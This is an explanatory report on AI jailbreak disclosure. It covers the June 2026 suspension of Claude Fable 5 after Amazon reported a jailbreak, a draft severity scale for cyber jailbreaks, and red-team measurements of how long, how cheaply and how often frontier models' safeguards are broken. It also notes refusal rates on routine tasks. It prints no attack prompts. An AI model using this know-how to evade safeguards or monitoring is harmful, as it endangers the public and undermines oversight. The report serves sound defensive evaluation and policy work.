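After a model's release, its developer may first learn of a jailbreak from an outsider. By long-standing custom in the software industry, someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, the vendor fixes it, and the finder publishes the details after an agreed period, often 90 days. AI developers are adapting this custom to jailbreaks, but they still disagree about which reports are serious. In June 2026, one of the most capable public models was offline for more than two weeks because of a dispute over one report.

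### From report to disclosure

The developer first has to confirm that the jailbreak works. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the developer has to run the technique many times and record how often it succeeds. A specialist must then check whether the answers are correct, because a jailbreak that produces confident but wrong instructions is much less serious than it looks in the transcript.

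The developer next grades the report to set how urgently staff respond, then repairs the weakness. A typical repair is to retrain a classifier on examples of the new attack. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can protect every user at once, without waiting for customers to install a fix as a software company must. But a stricter classifier usually blocks more harmless requests, and few software fixes have a comparable drawback. After a repair, testers should repeat the original attack, try variations on it and measure how many more harmless requests the system now blocks.

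Some jailbreaks keep working long after they become public. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded in 98–100% of attempts in every domain tested, including CBRN and cyber. DeepSeek could add a filter to its own service, but not to the copies that people have downloaded.

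Of the practices borrowed from software security, public disclosure fits jailbreaks least well. When a software company announces a flaw, its customers learn that they need to install the fix. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so publishing the full technique would mainly help researchers, other developers and attackers. But if the developer publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed the weakness or how long that took. A reasonable compromise is to publish the severity, the dates of the report and the fix, and the results of testing the fix, but keep the technique private.

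### Where outsiders can send reports

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests many developers' models before release, so he knows these procedures from the perspective of people who find jailbreaks.

Both companies run bug-bounty programmes for CBRN, which pay outsiders who find weaknesses but require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. For cyber, when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it opened a HackerOne programme where security researchers could submit possible jailbreaks of the model. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock. According to Gleave, the cyber channel is unpaid but does not require a non-disclosure agreement.

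An unpaid channel suits someone who comes across a jailbreak during other work, but it gives professionals little reason to spend hours looking for one. In Anthropic's paid tests of its January 2026 classifiers, the most successful attack on the final system took 30 hours to find. Paid programmes reward the search, but researchers who sign an agreement give up the freedom to publish, so they can't warn the public if the developer is slow to act.

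### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, a serious enough jailbreak of Fable 5 could give anyone the cyber capabilities that Anthropic had reserved for a few trusted partners. Within two days of the release, Amazon told the government that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The times of day in the table come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, and most of the later dates come from Anthropic.

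| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon shares its report with administration officials |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, about 5:30 p.m. | A White House letter informs Anthropic that export controls will apply to both models |
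| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, whether they lived abroad or in the United States. They covered citizens of allied countries and many of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

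Export controls were an odd remedy for a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 with its weakness unfixed, while a British hospital's security team would have lost access. The order reduced the risk from domestic attackers only because Anthropic could not apply it by nationality.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. The source at Anthropic said the government cited a "national security threat" in its 1 p.m. call and gave no further details. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

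#### What the government, Amazon and Anthropic argued

The government's case rested on the underlying model's capabilities. Sources told Axios that Amazon had shown officials how to reach parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat. An administration official said other companies' models did not cause the same concern because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said none of this would have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

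An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments commonly seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. But Axios' sources said Amazon had called the administration, as had at least five other companies. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had a lot to lose from the suspension. That makes it less likely that Amazon raised the alarm simply to hurt a competitor, but its reasons are unclear because it said very little in public.

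Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that people could get the same results from other models, and it later published the tests behind this argument. The reported technique had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had bypassed only its safety margin, where it blocks requests that are probably harmless.

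Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and took a similar view. She told Axios that the researchers had used the model much as ordinary defenders would, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

#### Who had the better case

Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence about the particular results in Amazon's report. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same demonstration, an attacker gains almost nothing by extracting it from Fable 5.

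The comparison is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have extracted. Anthropic ran it after learning which vulnerabilities to look for, and a model finds a flaw much more easily when directed to the right code. Anthropic does not say how much direction the weaker models received. The company also chose the models and judged the results, though others with access to the report could have repeated the test.

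Apart from those results, officials also worried that someone else might soon get further, because Amazon had got past the safeguards within two days. But Anthropic had deliberately designed the safeguards to also block requests it believed were mostly harmless, so getting one of those requests through is weak evidence that an attacker could get help with a serious attack.

The best support for Anthropic comes from the government's own testers at CAISI, who examined the safeguards from before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, the government shut down a model whose original safeguards its own experts later rated highly. On the public evidence, the suspension was an overreaction to this jailbreak. The government could have demanded a quick repair and a joint test before imposing controls, although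 its officials say they had already tried persuasion.

Anthropic did not handle the dispute perfectly either. On 12 June its officials told the administration that the report showed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By 30 June it was calling the same technique a bypass of its safeguards and had trained a new classifier to stop it. Both descriptions can be true if "flaw" means only a weakness that exposes dangerous capabilities, but an administration official who heard the first could easily have thought Anthropic was dismissing the problem.

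#### What the repair achieved

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the rest, the model may reveal information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Otherwise, a determined user could succeed by retrying until one attempt got through.

The 99% also applies only to "the specific technique" in Amazon's report, not to variations of it or to unrelated jailbreaks. Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June, but it expected people to find further minor and narrow ones. It also said that making any model completely immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

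The fix also caused more false positives, and it prevented very little harm if the technique gave attackers nothing they could not get from Haiku 4.5. Anthropic may still have been right to make the fix, since it restored access to the model, but the benefit was largely political.

As a result of the affair, Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and to share each fix so that they can test it independently. One person told Axios that the controls amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because other companies would now avoid crossing the White House. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, through a durable and transparent process.

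### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Without one, developers can't decide consistently which reports to handle first, and governments can't decide when to step in. Anthropic began working on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, and published an early draft after Fable 5 returned.

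The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What graders judge | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
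| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

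The first two axes cover what the attacker gets, and the other two cover how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. Capability gain depends on cyber expertise, while ease of weaponization depends on skill with language models. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter days to operate but produces excellent exploits would score high on capability gain and low on ease. If someone later built the technique into a simple tool, its ease score would rise even though the exploits were no better.

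Graders also rate the capability gain lower when the output is unreliable. If the model produces 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker still needs enough expertise to pick out the real ones.

#### From four scores to one level

Graders add the four scores, and the total determines the provisional level. Adding makes sense if each point represents a multiple of the danger, as on the scales for earthquakes. Suppose that every point doubles the danger. A jailbreak with scores *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* is then more dangerous than one with no points by a factor of

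2^a × 2^b × 2^c × 2^d = 2^(a + b + c + d).

The doubling is only an illustration, but it shows why a sum alone would overrate some jailbreaks. A zero on one axis multiplies the danger by one, so it doesn't cancel the other scores. A jailbreak that was public, easy and broad could still get a high total even if it gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic prevents this with a separate rule that stops grading and assigns CJS-0 if the capability gain is zero.

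Jailbreaks with the same total score can require different responses. For example, a secret jailbreak might total five points, with three for capability gain, one each for breadth and ease, and none for discoverability. A public jailbreak might also total five, with two for capability gain and one on each of the other axes. The developer has to block the public one immediately, even if the first fix is crude. It may have time to build a better fix for the secret one, but that jailbreak's score will rise if the technique leaks. A developer that shares only the final level with other companies or the government would leave out this difference.

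The provisional level is a floor. Graders may raise it if they think that the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising a level:

- The jailbreak has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no quick way to repair the weakness.
- Attackers could combine the jailbreak with other unrepaired ones.

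The first of these corrects a weakness in the breadth axis. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if that vulnerability affects millions of computers.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms their severity. Its June announcement set no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks. A grade is much more useful to outsiders when it comes with a deadline for action, because they can then check whether the developer met it.

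#### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool used by many kinds of software. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on affected machines. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find Log4Shell at different times.

A jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would receive a more severe grade in December 2021 than today, because the available alternatives have changed. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would give an attacker a large capability gain. Today Log4Shell is well known and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is therefore zero, so grading stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

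A later assessment can produce a lower sum because the baseline has moved. This is consistent with the rule that graders may not lower a score, which only stops them from using their discretion to go below the sum at the time of grading. Capability gain scores will tend to fall as open-weight models improve, and discoverability scores will tend to rise as techniques spread. Every CJS level therefore needs a date, and developers should regrade old, unrepaired jailbreaks from time to time.

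The example works for finding a flaw but less well for exploiting one. Many organisations leave known flaws unrepaired for years, and Epoch AI found that an open model could turn public fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. A jailbroken model that attacked thousands of unpatched machines faster than existing tools would give criminals an advantage, even if every scanner could detect the flaw. Graders can account for this by comparing the whole attack with what existing tools can do, rather than assuming that attackers gain nothing when a flaw is already public.

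By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero for capability gain, because every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit. An official who thought the technique could reach Mythos-level capabilities would give it a high score. The scale would not have settled that disagreement, but it would have focused both sides on whether weaker models could do the same work under the same conditions, which they could have tested within days.

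### The Frontier Model Forum's version

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match Anthropic's axes of capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization.

The change of sponsor matters because a scale is of little use for comparison if only one company applies it. The Forum includes Meta and OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named as partners in June. Its members have already agreed to share information about jailbreaks, and a common grade would let the recipient of a report see quickly how serious the sender considers the jailbreak.

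Ferreira compares the Forum's system to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS doesn't suit jailbreaks well because it mostly measures damage to the system that contains the flaw, such as stolen data or an outage. A jailbroken model usually keeps working normally, and the harm falls on someone else.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons for jailbreaks from CVSS and two other systems for ranking software flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. With Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an organisation follows a decision tree to an action, such as fixing the flaw at once or waiting for the next routine update. Security teams adopted EPSS and SSVC partly because they can't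 tell from a severity score how likely an attack is or how to respond.

Anthropic's scale combines severity and likelihood in one number. This is convenient for a quick message to a government, but it hides whether a jailbreak is dangerous because of what it unlocks or because it is widely available. Developers could keep the single number and lose less information by always publishing the four axis scores with it. They could also learn from EPSS by recording which jailbreaks attackers go on to use and checking whether those had scored high.

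0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an older scheme, also inspired by CVSS, from Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for generative AI. One of its main criteria is "blast radius", the number of models and vendors a jailbreak affects. A technique that works on ten models counts as far more dangerous than one that works on a single one.

Anthropic's four axes don't include this, which could distort the grades. If one technique jailbreaks ten equally capable models from different companies, each company could argue that its own capability gain is low because attackers can get the same help from the other nine. All ten would give a low grade to a jailbreak that had disabled the whole industry's safeguards. To avoid this, graders should compare a jailbroken model with what attackers could get from other models if those models' safeguards were intact.

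### Objections to the scale

Much of the grading depends on judgement, and reasonable experts could disagree about whether a jailbreak "significantly" speeds up an expert. If one grader scores a jailbreak one point higher than another grader does on each of two axes, their totals differ by two points. Under the doubling in the earlier illustration, the first grader rates the jailbreak as four times as dangerous as the second does.

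Anthropic concedes that any scoring method will be imperfect, but says that communicating even an approximate severity has value. This is a good but partial answer, since the argument in June had no shared terms at all. The Forum or an outside body could also measure how much scorers disagree by giving the same 20 jailbreaks to several teams and comparing their scores. It could then rewrite the criteria that produced the widest spread.

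A more serious problem is that developers grade their own models. A company that has just launched a product has a strong incentive to conclude that a jailbreak gives attackers little help. The floor rule provides some protection because managers can't use their discretion to lower the total, but they can still choose low scores on the four axes. Gleave says that developers contest the severity of reports even from FAR.AI, which has contacts at many companies.

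Moving the scale to the Forum does not solve this, because all six of its members are developers. Software security is a better model, because a vendor can score its own flaw but NIST's National Vulnerability Database has also published its own scores, so readers can see when the two disagree. CAISI could publish its own scores for serious jailbreaks, and Anthropic has already promised to share its repairs for government testing. The Fable 5 case suggests that the government should leave this grading to technical staff, since CAISI judged the safeguards much more favourably than the White House did.

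The CJS scale also covers only cyber. Parts of it would transfer easily to biology and chemistry, where breadth matters even more because a novice needs correct help with many consecutive steps. But capability gain would be much harder to grade. A tester can run an exploit on an isolated computer and learn within minutes whether it works, but nobody can safely test instructions for a biological or chemical weapon. Graders would have to rely on expert opinion or harmless substitutes.

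Biological and chemical jailbreaks would also not become less important in the way the Log4Shell example suggests, because a dangerous biological method still works after it becomes public, whereas software owners can repair a flaw once it is known. A lower capability gain for one model would therefore not mean that the world had become safer.

Companies running CBRN bounty programmes have tended to use a rough substitute for a scale, defining success in advance as a universal jailbreak. This makes payment simple, but a jailbreak that gets a full answer to only the single most dangerous question can fail to qualify. A graded scale would give the finder a reason to report such a jailbreak and the developer a reason to fix it quickly.

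Outsiders who find jailbreaks have weak protection under all of these arrangements. Gleave reports that developers listen to findings but set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act. Testing for jailbreaks also looks much like misuse, so finders risk losing their accounts when the monitoring meant to catch attackers flags them. Many software companies offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take action against researchers who follow published rules. AI developers could offer the same to anyone who registers before testing.

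Scoring discoverability may put discreet finders at a disadvantage. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on that axis, which lowers its grade and makes the repair less urgent than if the finder had published it. The score is accurate, since a secret jailbreak is less dangerous for the moment, but it rewards publishing, which developers want to discourage. A fixed repair deadline that applies whether or not the technique is secret would remove most of that incentive.

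Non-disclosure agreements are easiest to justify in biology, where a published jailbreak could help someone do lasting harm. Even there, an agreement could let the finder reveal after 90 days that a weakness exists, how severe it is and whether the developer has fixed it. Amazon could get the White House to act on its report within a day, but an independent researcher whose report goes unanswered has little leverage beyond the right to say so publicly.

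## How well safeguards hold against determined attackers

The same model's safeguards can hold in one test and fail in another, because testers imitate different attackers, give them different budgets and define success differently. UK AISI measures how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It has published some of these results, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports others. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker with little skill and an automated toolkit would need to spend. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and Gray Swan also runs public red-teaming contests.

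Two tests from the summer of 2026 used a lower standard for success. In *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Constantin (2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco attacked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in short conversations. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used an AI model, without a human expert, to attack two Anthropic models.

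| Test | Attacker | Effort or budget | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, two leading models released six months apart (2024–2025) | Expert red-teamers | As long as it took | A universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes for the older model, over 7 hours for the newer |
| AISI on GPT-5.6, as OpenAI reports (July 2026) | Experts with inside information about the safeguards | Several rounds | A universal jailbreak for cyber misuse | Found in every round, often within hours |
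| FAR.AI (July 2026) | A low-effort attacker with an automated toolkit | The estimated cost is the result | Success on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a domain | Grok 4.5: $58 for all domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro: under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: none found, estimated cost above $14,000 |
| Gray Swan, benchmarks (November 2026) | A set of single-message and longer jailbreak attacks | One attempt | A "break" of the chemical or biological safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra: 1.4% chemical, 2.9% biological |
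| Gray Swan, contest (November 2026) | 4,508 participants | 5.7 million messages in 12 days | A "break" | 2.8% of messages |
| Cisco, as Constantin reports (July 2026) | Company researchers | Five conversational turns | Information about biological weapons | Success rates of up to 88% |
| Italian institute (June 2026) | An AI model | Automated search | A harmful answer, confirmed by a panel of AI judges | At worst, 6.1% of requests for Fable 5 and 11.5% for Opus 4.8 |

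### Expert attackers

AISI broke every system in its trends report, so the time each one took is the more informative result. AISI broke the older model in the table in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The newer one took more than seven hours and required AISI's team to develop a new universal jailbreak. AISI links this roughly fortyfold increase to the layers companies had added, such as classifiers, and to their greater effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. It expects a novice would need far longer than its experts.

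The fortyfold figure is rough. It compares only two models, and the 10 minutes leaves out the time someone else had spent discovering the weakness, which makes the older model look weaker than it was. The testers still needed hours in the second test, but they had six more months of practice by then, which makes the newer model look weaker than it was.

The gains were also narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A system card can therefore accurately describe a model's biological safeguards as strong while a social media post accurately reports that the same model is easy to jailbreak for another purpose. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break. Davies also found open-weight models about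 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Even within a protected category, AISI found some malicious requests that models answered without any jailbreak.

There is little sign that smarter models are harder to fool. In data from a contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on graduate-level science questions explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the gains in resistance mainly to deliberate investment by developers. That fits the differences between companies, and between biology and other areas, much better than an explanation based on intelligence.

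In 2026, AISI produced a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 with six hours of work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that these included tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

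The next model, GPT-5.6, did no better against the same team from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI found universal jailbreaks that allowed long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public tests of offensive cyber skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. In February 2026, AISI had also announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

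AISI has published less evidence about the models released since. OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for GPT-6 Astra describes work by SecureBio and four private firms, but none by AISI. AISI ran its network tests of that model with the safeguards off, so they measured only its capability. In September, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic did not give AISI its newest model before release. AISI can still test a released model, but the developer can no longer fix what AISI finds before the public gets access. This loss matters because no other outside tester has published comparable results from experts over several years.

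### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI imitated a much less skilled attacker who recombines known jailbreaks with the toolkit that Timm and colleagues built. A person could find some of the building blocks on public forums and code repositories in about 15 minutes. The team ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, then estimated what such an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak.

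A simple version of such an estimate divides the cost of trying one attack by the share of attacks that work:

expected cost = c / f

If one trial costs $5 and one attack in 20 is a universal jailbreak, the attacker can expect to pay $5 / 0.05 = $100 to find one. If every attack fails, testers can only put an upper limit on that share. After 1,000 failures, the share is probably below 0.3%, so the expected cost is probably above about $1,700. After 10,000 failures, this lower limit on cost would be ten times higher, even though the model had not changed.

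The $14,000 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound of this kind, and it depends partly on how long FAR.AI searched. The true price could be slightly higher or a thousand times higher. The search succeeded for Grok 4.5, so its $58 figure is not a lower bound. Grok's price in the cyber domain alone was $24.

Neither figure is a market price. The low figures are too low for an attacker without FAR.AI's toolkit, who would have to build one first. But a skilled attacker would probably find a jailbreak sooner, as the expert-guided attacks on Gemini and Grok showed, and FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out of the test.

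Even the $14,000 floor offers limited reassurance. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case has a budget of just under $30,000 and could afford a price slightly above the floor. However, that novice would probably lose accounts during the search and would need to know how to run it.

The differences in cost between models are much more reliable than any single cost estimate. FAR.AI tested all four models with the same attacks, and the strongest two cost at least 47 times as much to break as Gemini 3.1 Pro and at least 240 times as much as Grok 4.5. All the weaknesses it found belong to known classes of attack that other developers already defend against.

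#### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI built its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on that last finding. The Standard specifies attacks that any leading model should withstand, and it relies only on defences that at least one developer already runs in a live product. Version 1.0 covers a base set of popular jailbreak techniques and systematic ways of combining them. FAR.AI suggests governments could require the Standard when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models most need further testing.

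Under this design, a company that fails loses its best excuse, that the science is too young, because a competitor has already solved the problem at commercial scale. The design would also be easier to enforce than the loosely worded thresholds in safety frameworks.

Because of this design, the Standard cannot require developers to stop an attack that none of them can stop, so it will improve the weakest companies' safeguards without pushing the strongest companies to do better. FAR.AI says that passing does not certify a model as secure. A fixed set of attacks also encourages developers to train against those attacks in particular, so the Standard will need regular updates to stay useful. FAR.AI says it will keep making the Standard stricter.

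### Why GPT-5.6 Sol both held and broke

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found one in every round of testing. FAR.AI's Gleave sees no conflict between these results. In August, he and Rich Barton-Cooper wrote that the most recent universal jailbreak of a leading model had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Access explains part of the difference. AISI's team had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the monitoring model's chain of thought, and could see immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker sees only a refusal and has to guess which layer caused it. FAR.AI's attacks were also automated and did not adapt to the model's responses, while a human expert's work consists mostly of adapting to them.

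The two teams may also have attacked different defences. AISI tested before the 9 July launch, and OpenAI then worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported. FAR.AI published its results on 29 July, so it probably faced stronger safeguards than AISI did in its early rounds.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With the original safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after further repairs it solved none. The final result applies only to that jailbreak, and AISI's repeated success suggests that others were still available.

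GPT-5.6 Sol therefore seems to resist people who recombine known tricks, but not experts who have inside information and a few hours. Most real attackers fall between the two. A criminal group, for example, may have the experts' skill but not their classifier feedback. How much longer AISI's experts would need without that feedback is probably the most useful unpublished number. AISI could measure it by having two equally skilled teams attack the same model, one with the feedback and one with only a customer's access.

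### What a 1.4% break rate means

Gray Swan's benchmarks cover 54 models. The table shows the three newest with published results in both chemistry and biology, along with the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
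|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

If a model stops 98.6% of attempts, an attacker who tries fifty times would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. Fifty attempts might take an afternoon by hand or a few minutes with a script. Halving the success rate per attempt would not help much, because the attacker could make twice as many attempts.

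#### Why real attempts are not independent

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, but safeguards cover some requests better than others. Suppose that half of all requests are impossible to break and the other half break 2.8% of the time. The average is still 1.4%, but the chance of success after 50 attempts at one request is 0.5 × (1 − 0.972⁵⁰), or 38% instead of 51%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50%. An attacker who needs one particular answer may never get it, while one who will accept any harmful answer succeeds quickly.

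Learning has the opposite effect, since someone who has found a universal jailbreak no longer faces a 1.4% chance at all.

Gray Swan's "Hazard Hunt" contest in November 2026 suggests that skill matters a great deal. The 4,508 participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each, and 2.8% of all messages produced a break. If every message had the same independent chance, practically anyone who sent that many would have succeeded. But only 1,179 participants, or 26%, achieved at least one break, and they averaged 133 each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, so the totals don't show exactly how much the participants' skill varied. Even so, developers should worry more about the quarter who succeed, and especially the few best, than about the average attacker.

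The contest's figures also can't be compared directly with the benchmarks', because the contest counts each message as an attempt, while a benchmark attempt can involve several turns of conversation. Break rates in the contest ran from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and a rate of 0.3% per message could easily correspond to a few per cent per conversation.

#### Why real attempts are not free

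Failed attempts can also get attackers banned. If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, an attacker succeeds before being banned about 42% of the time when each failure has a 2% chance of triggering a ban, but only 12% of the time when that chance is 10%. When so few attempts succeed, a developer can therefore gain at least as much from detecting failed attempts as from preventing a few more successes.

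Before cutting off an account it considers higher-risk, OpenAI can also switch GPT-6 Astra to a stricter setting in which the model refuses a wider range of dual-use requests. Later attempts from that account may then be less likely to succeed than the first.

Benchmarks generally leave out both effects, so published break rates overstate how often an attacker with one ordinary account would succeed. The rates are more accurate for an attacker with a supply of stolen or resold accounts, which Anthropic's misuse cases show is a realistic possibility.

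### Tests that count a single harmful answer

Cisco's attack success rate of 88% is far higher than Gray Swan's rates of about 3–6% for biology. The models differ, since Cisco published in July and Gray Swan in November, but newer safeguards alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Cisco also let its researchers steer each conversation over several turns, and the 88% is the highest rate it found, not an average.

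Constantin describes what the models gave away as "information about biological weapons", which could mean the history of a state programme or working instructions. The article also says that biology experts judged some ChatGPT answers "dangerously accurate", but those were answers to real users, not part of Cisco's test. Cisco's result is good evidence that none of the three products reliably keeps a short conversation away from biological weapons, but weak evidence about whether any of them would help someone build one.

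A model with no known universal jailbreak can still produce hundreds of harmful answers. The Italian institute's attacker got 702 confirmed harmful completions from Fable 5 and 1,620 from Opus 4.8, usually within one or two rounds of refinement. Attacks that adapted to the model's answers did much better than fixed ones, which supports the view that FAR.AI's non-adaptive test understates the danger.

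The institute overstates its own results when it concludes that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". Its strongest search failed on 94% of the requests it put to Fable 5, so an attacker with one specific goal would usually have failed. "Cheaply breakable on some requests" would be fairer. A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), adds Fable 5.1 and covers 7,826 requests in ten categories of harm. A result counts only if at least four of five AI judges agree, which makes the counts more trustworthy. However, the overall rate combines all ten categories, so it is not a rate for weapons.

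Models accept some dangerous requests without any jailbreak. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes 46 fictional research tasks that look legitimate but conceal a biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of models and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% for these tasks and from 7% to 74% for routine tasks.

xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that the company's Grok 4.6 did best on LatchBio's benchmark at refusing hazardous tasks while completing routine ones. Weeks earlier, Grok 4.5 had been the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's test. xAI may have improved its safeguards, but the two tests also measure different things, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. LatchBio tests whether a model recognises a danger that nobody has pointed out, while FAR.AI tests whether it keeps refusing when someone tries to manipulate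 it.

Dates matter too, since SecureBio found that BioTIER scores change from one day to the next.

### Comparing domains and developers

Most of the evidence suggests biological safeguards are stronger than cyber safeguards. OpenAI found that, on deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology activity and 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity, so it missed nearly four times as large a share in cyber. With classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra refused 97–98% of the biology jailbreaks in a fixed set and 91.5% of the cyber ones. Grok 4.5 was also cheaper to break in cyber than across all domains.

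The ranking of domains can change with the choice of attacks. On the same fixed set, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the cyber jailbreaks but only 6–10% of the biology ones. OpenAI had built these prompts to defeat earlier models, including Sol. A comparison between domains is fair only if the attacks on each are equally strong, and nobody has a good way to check that.

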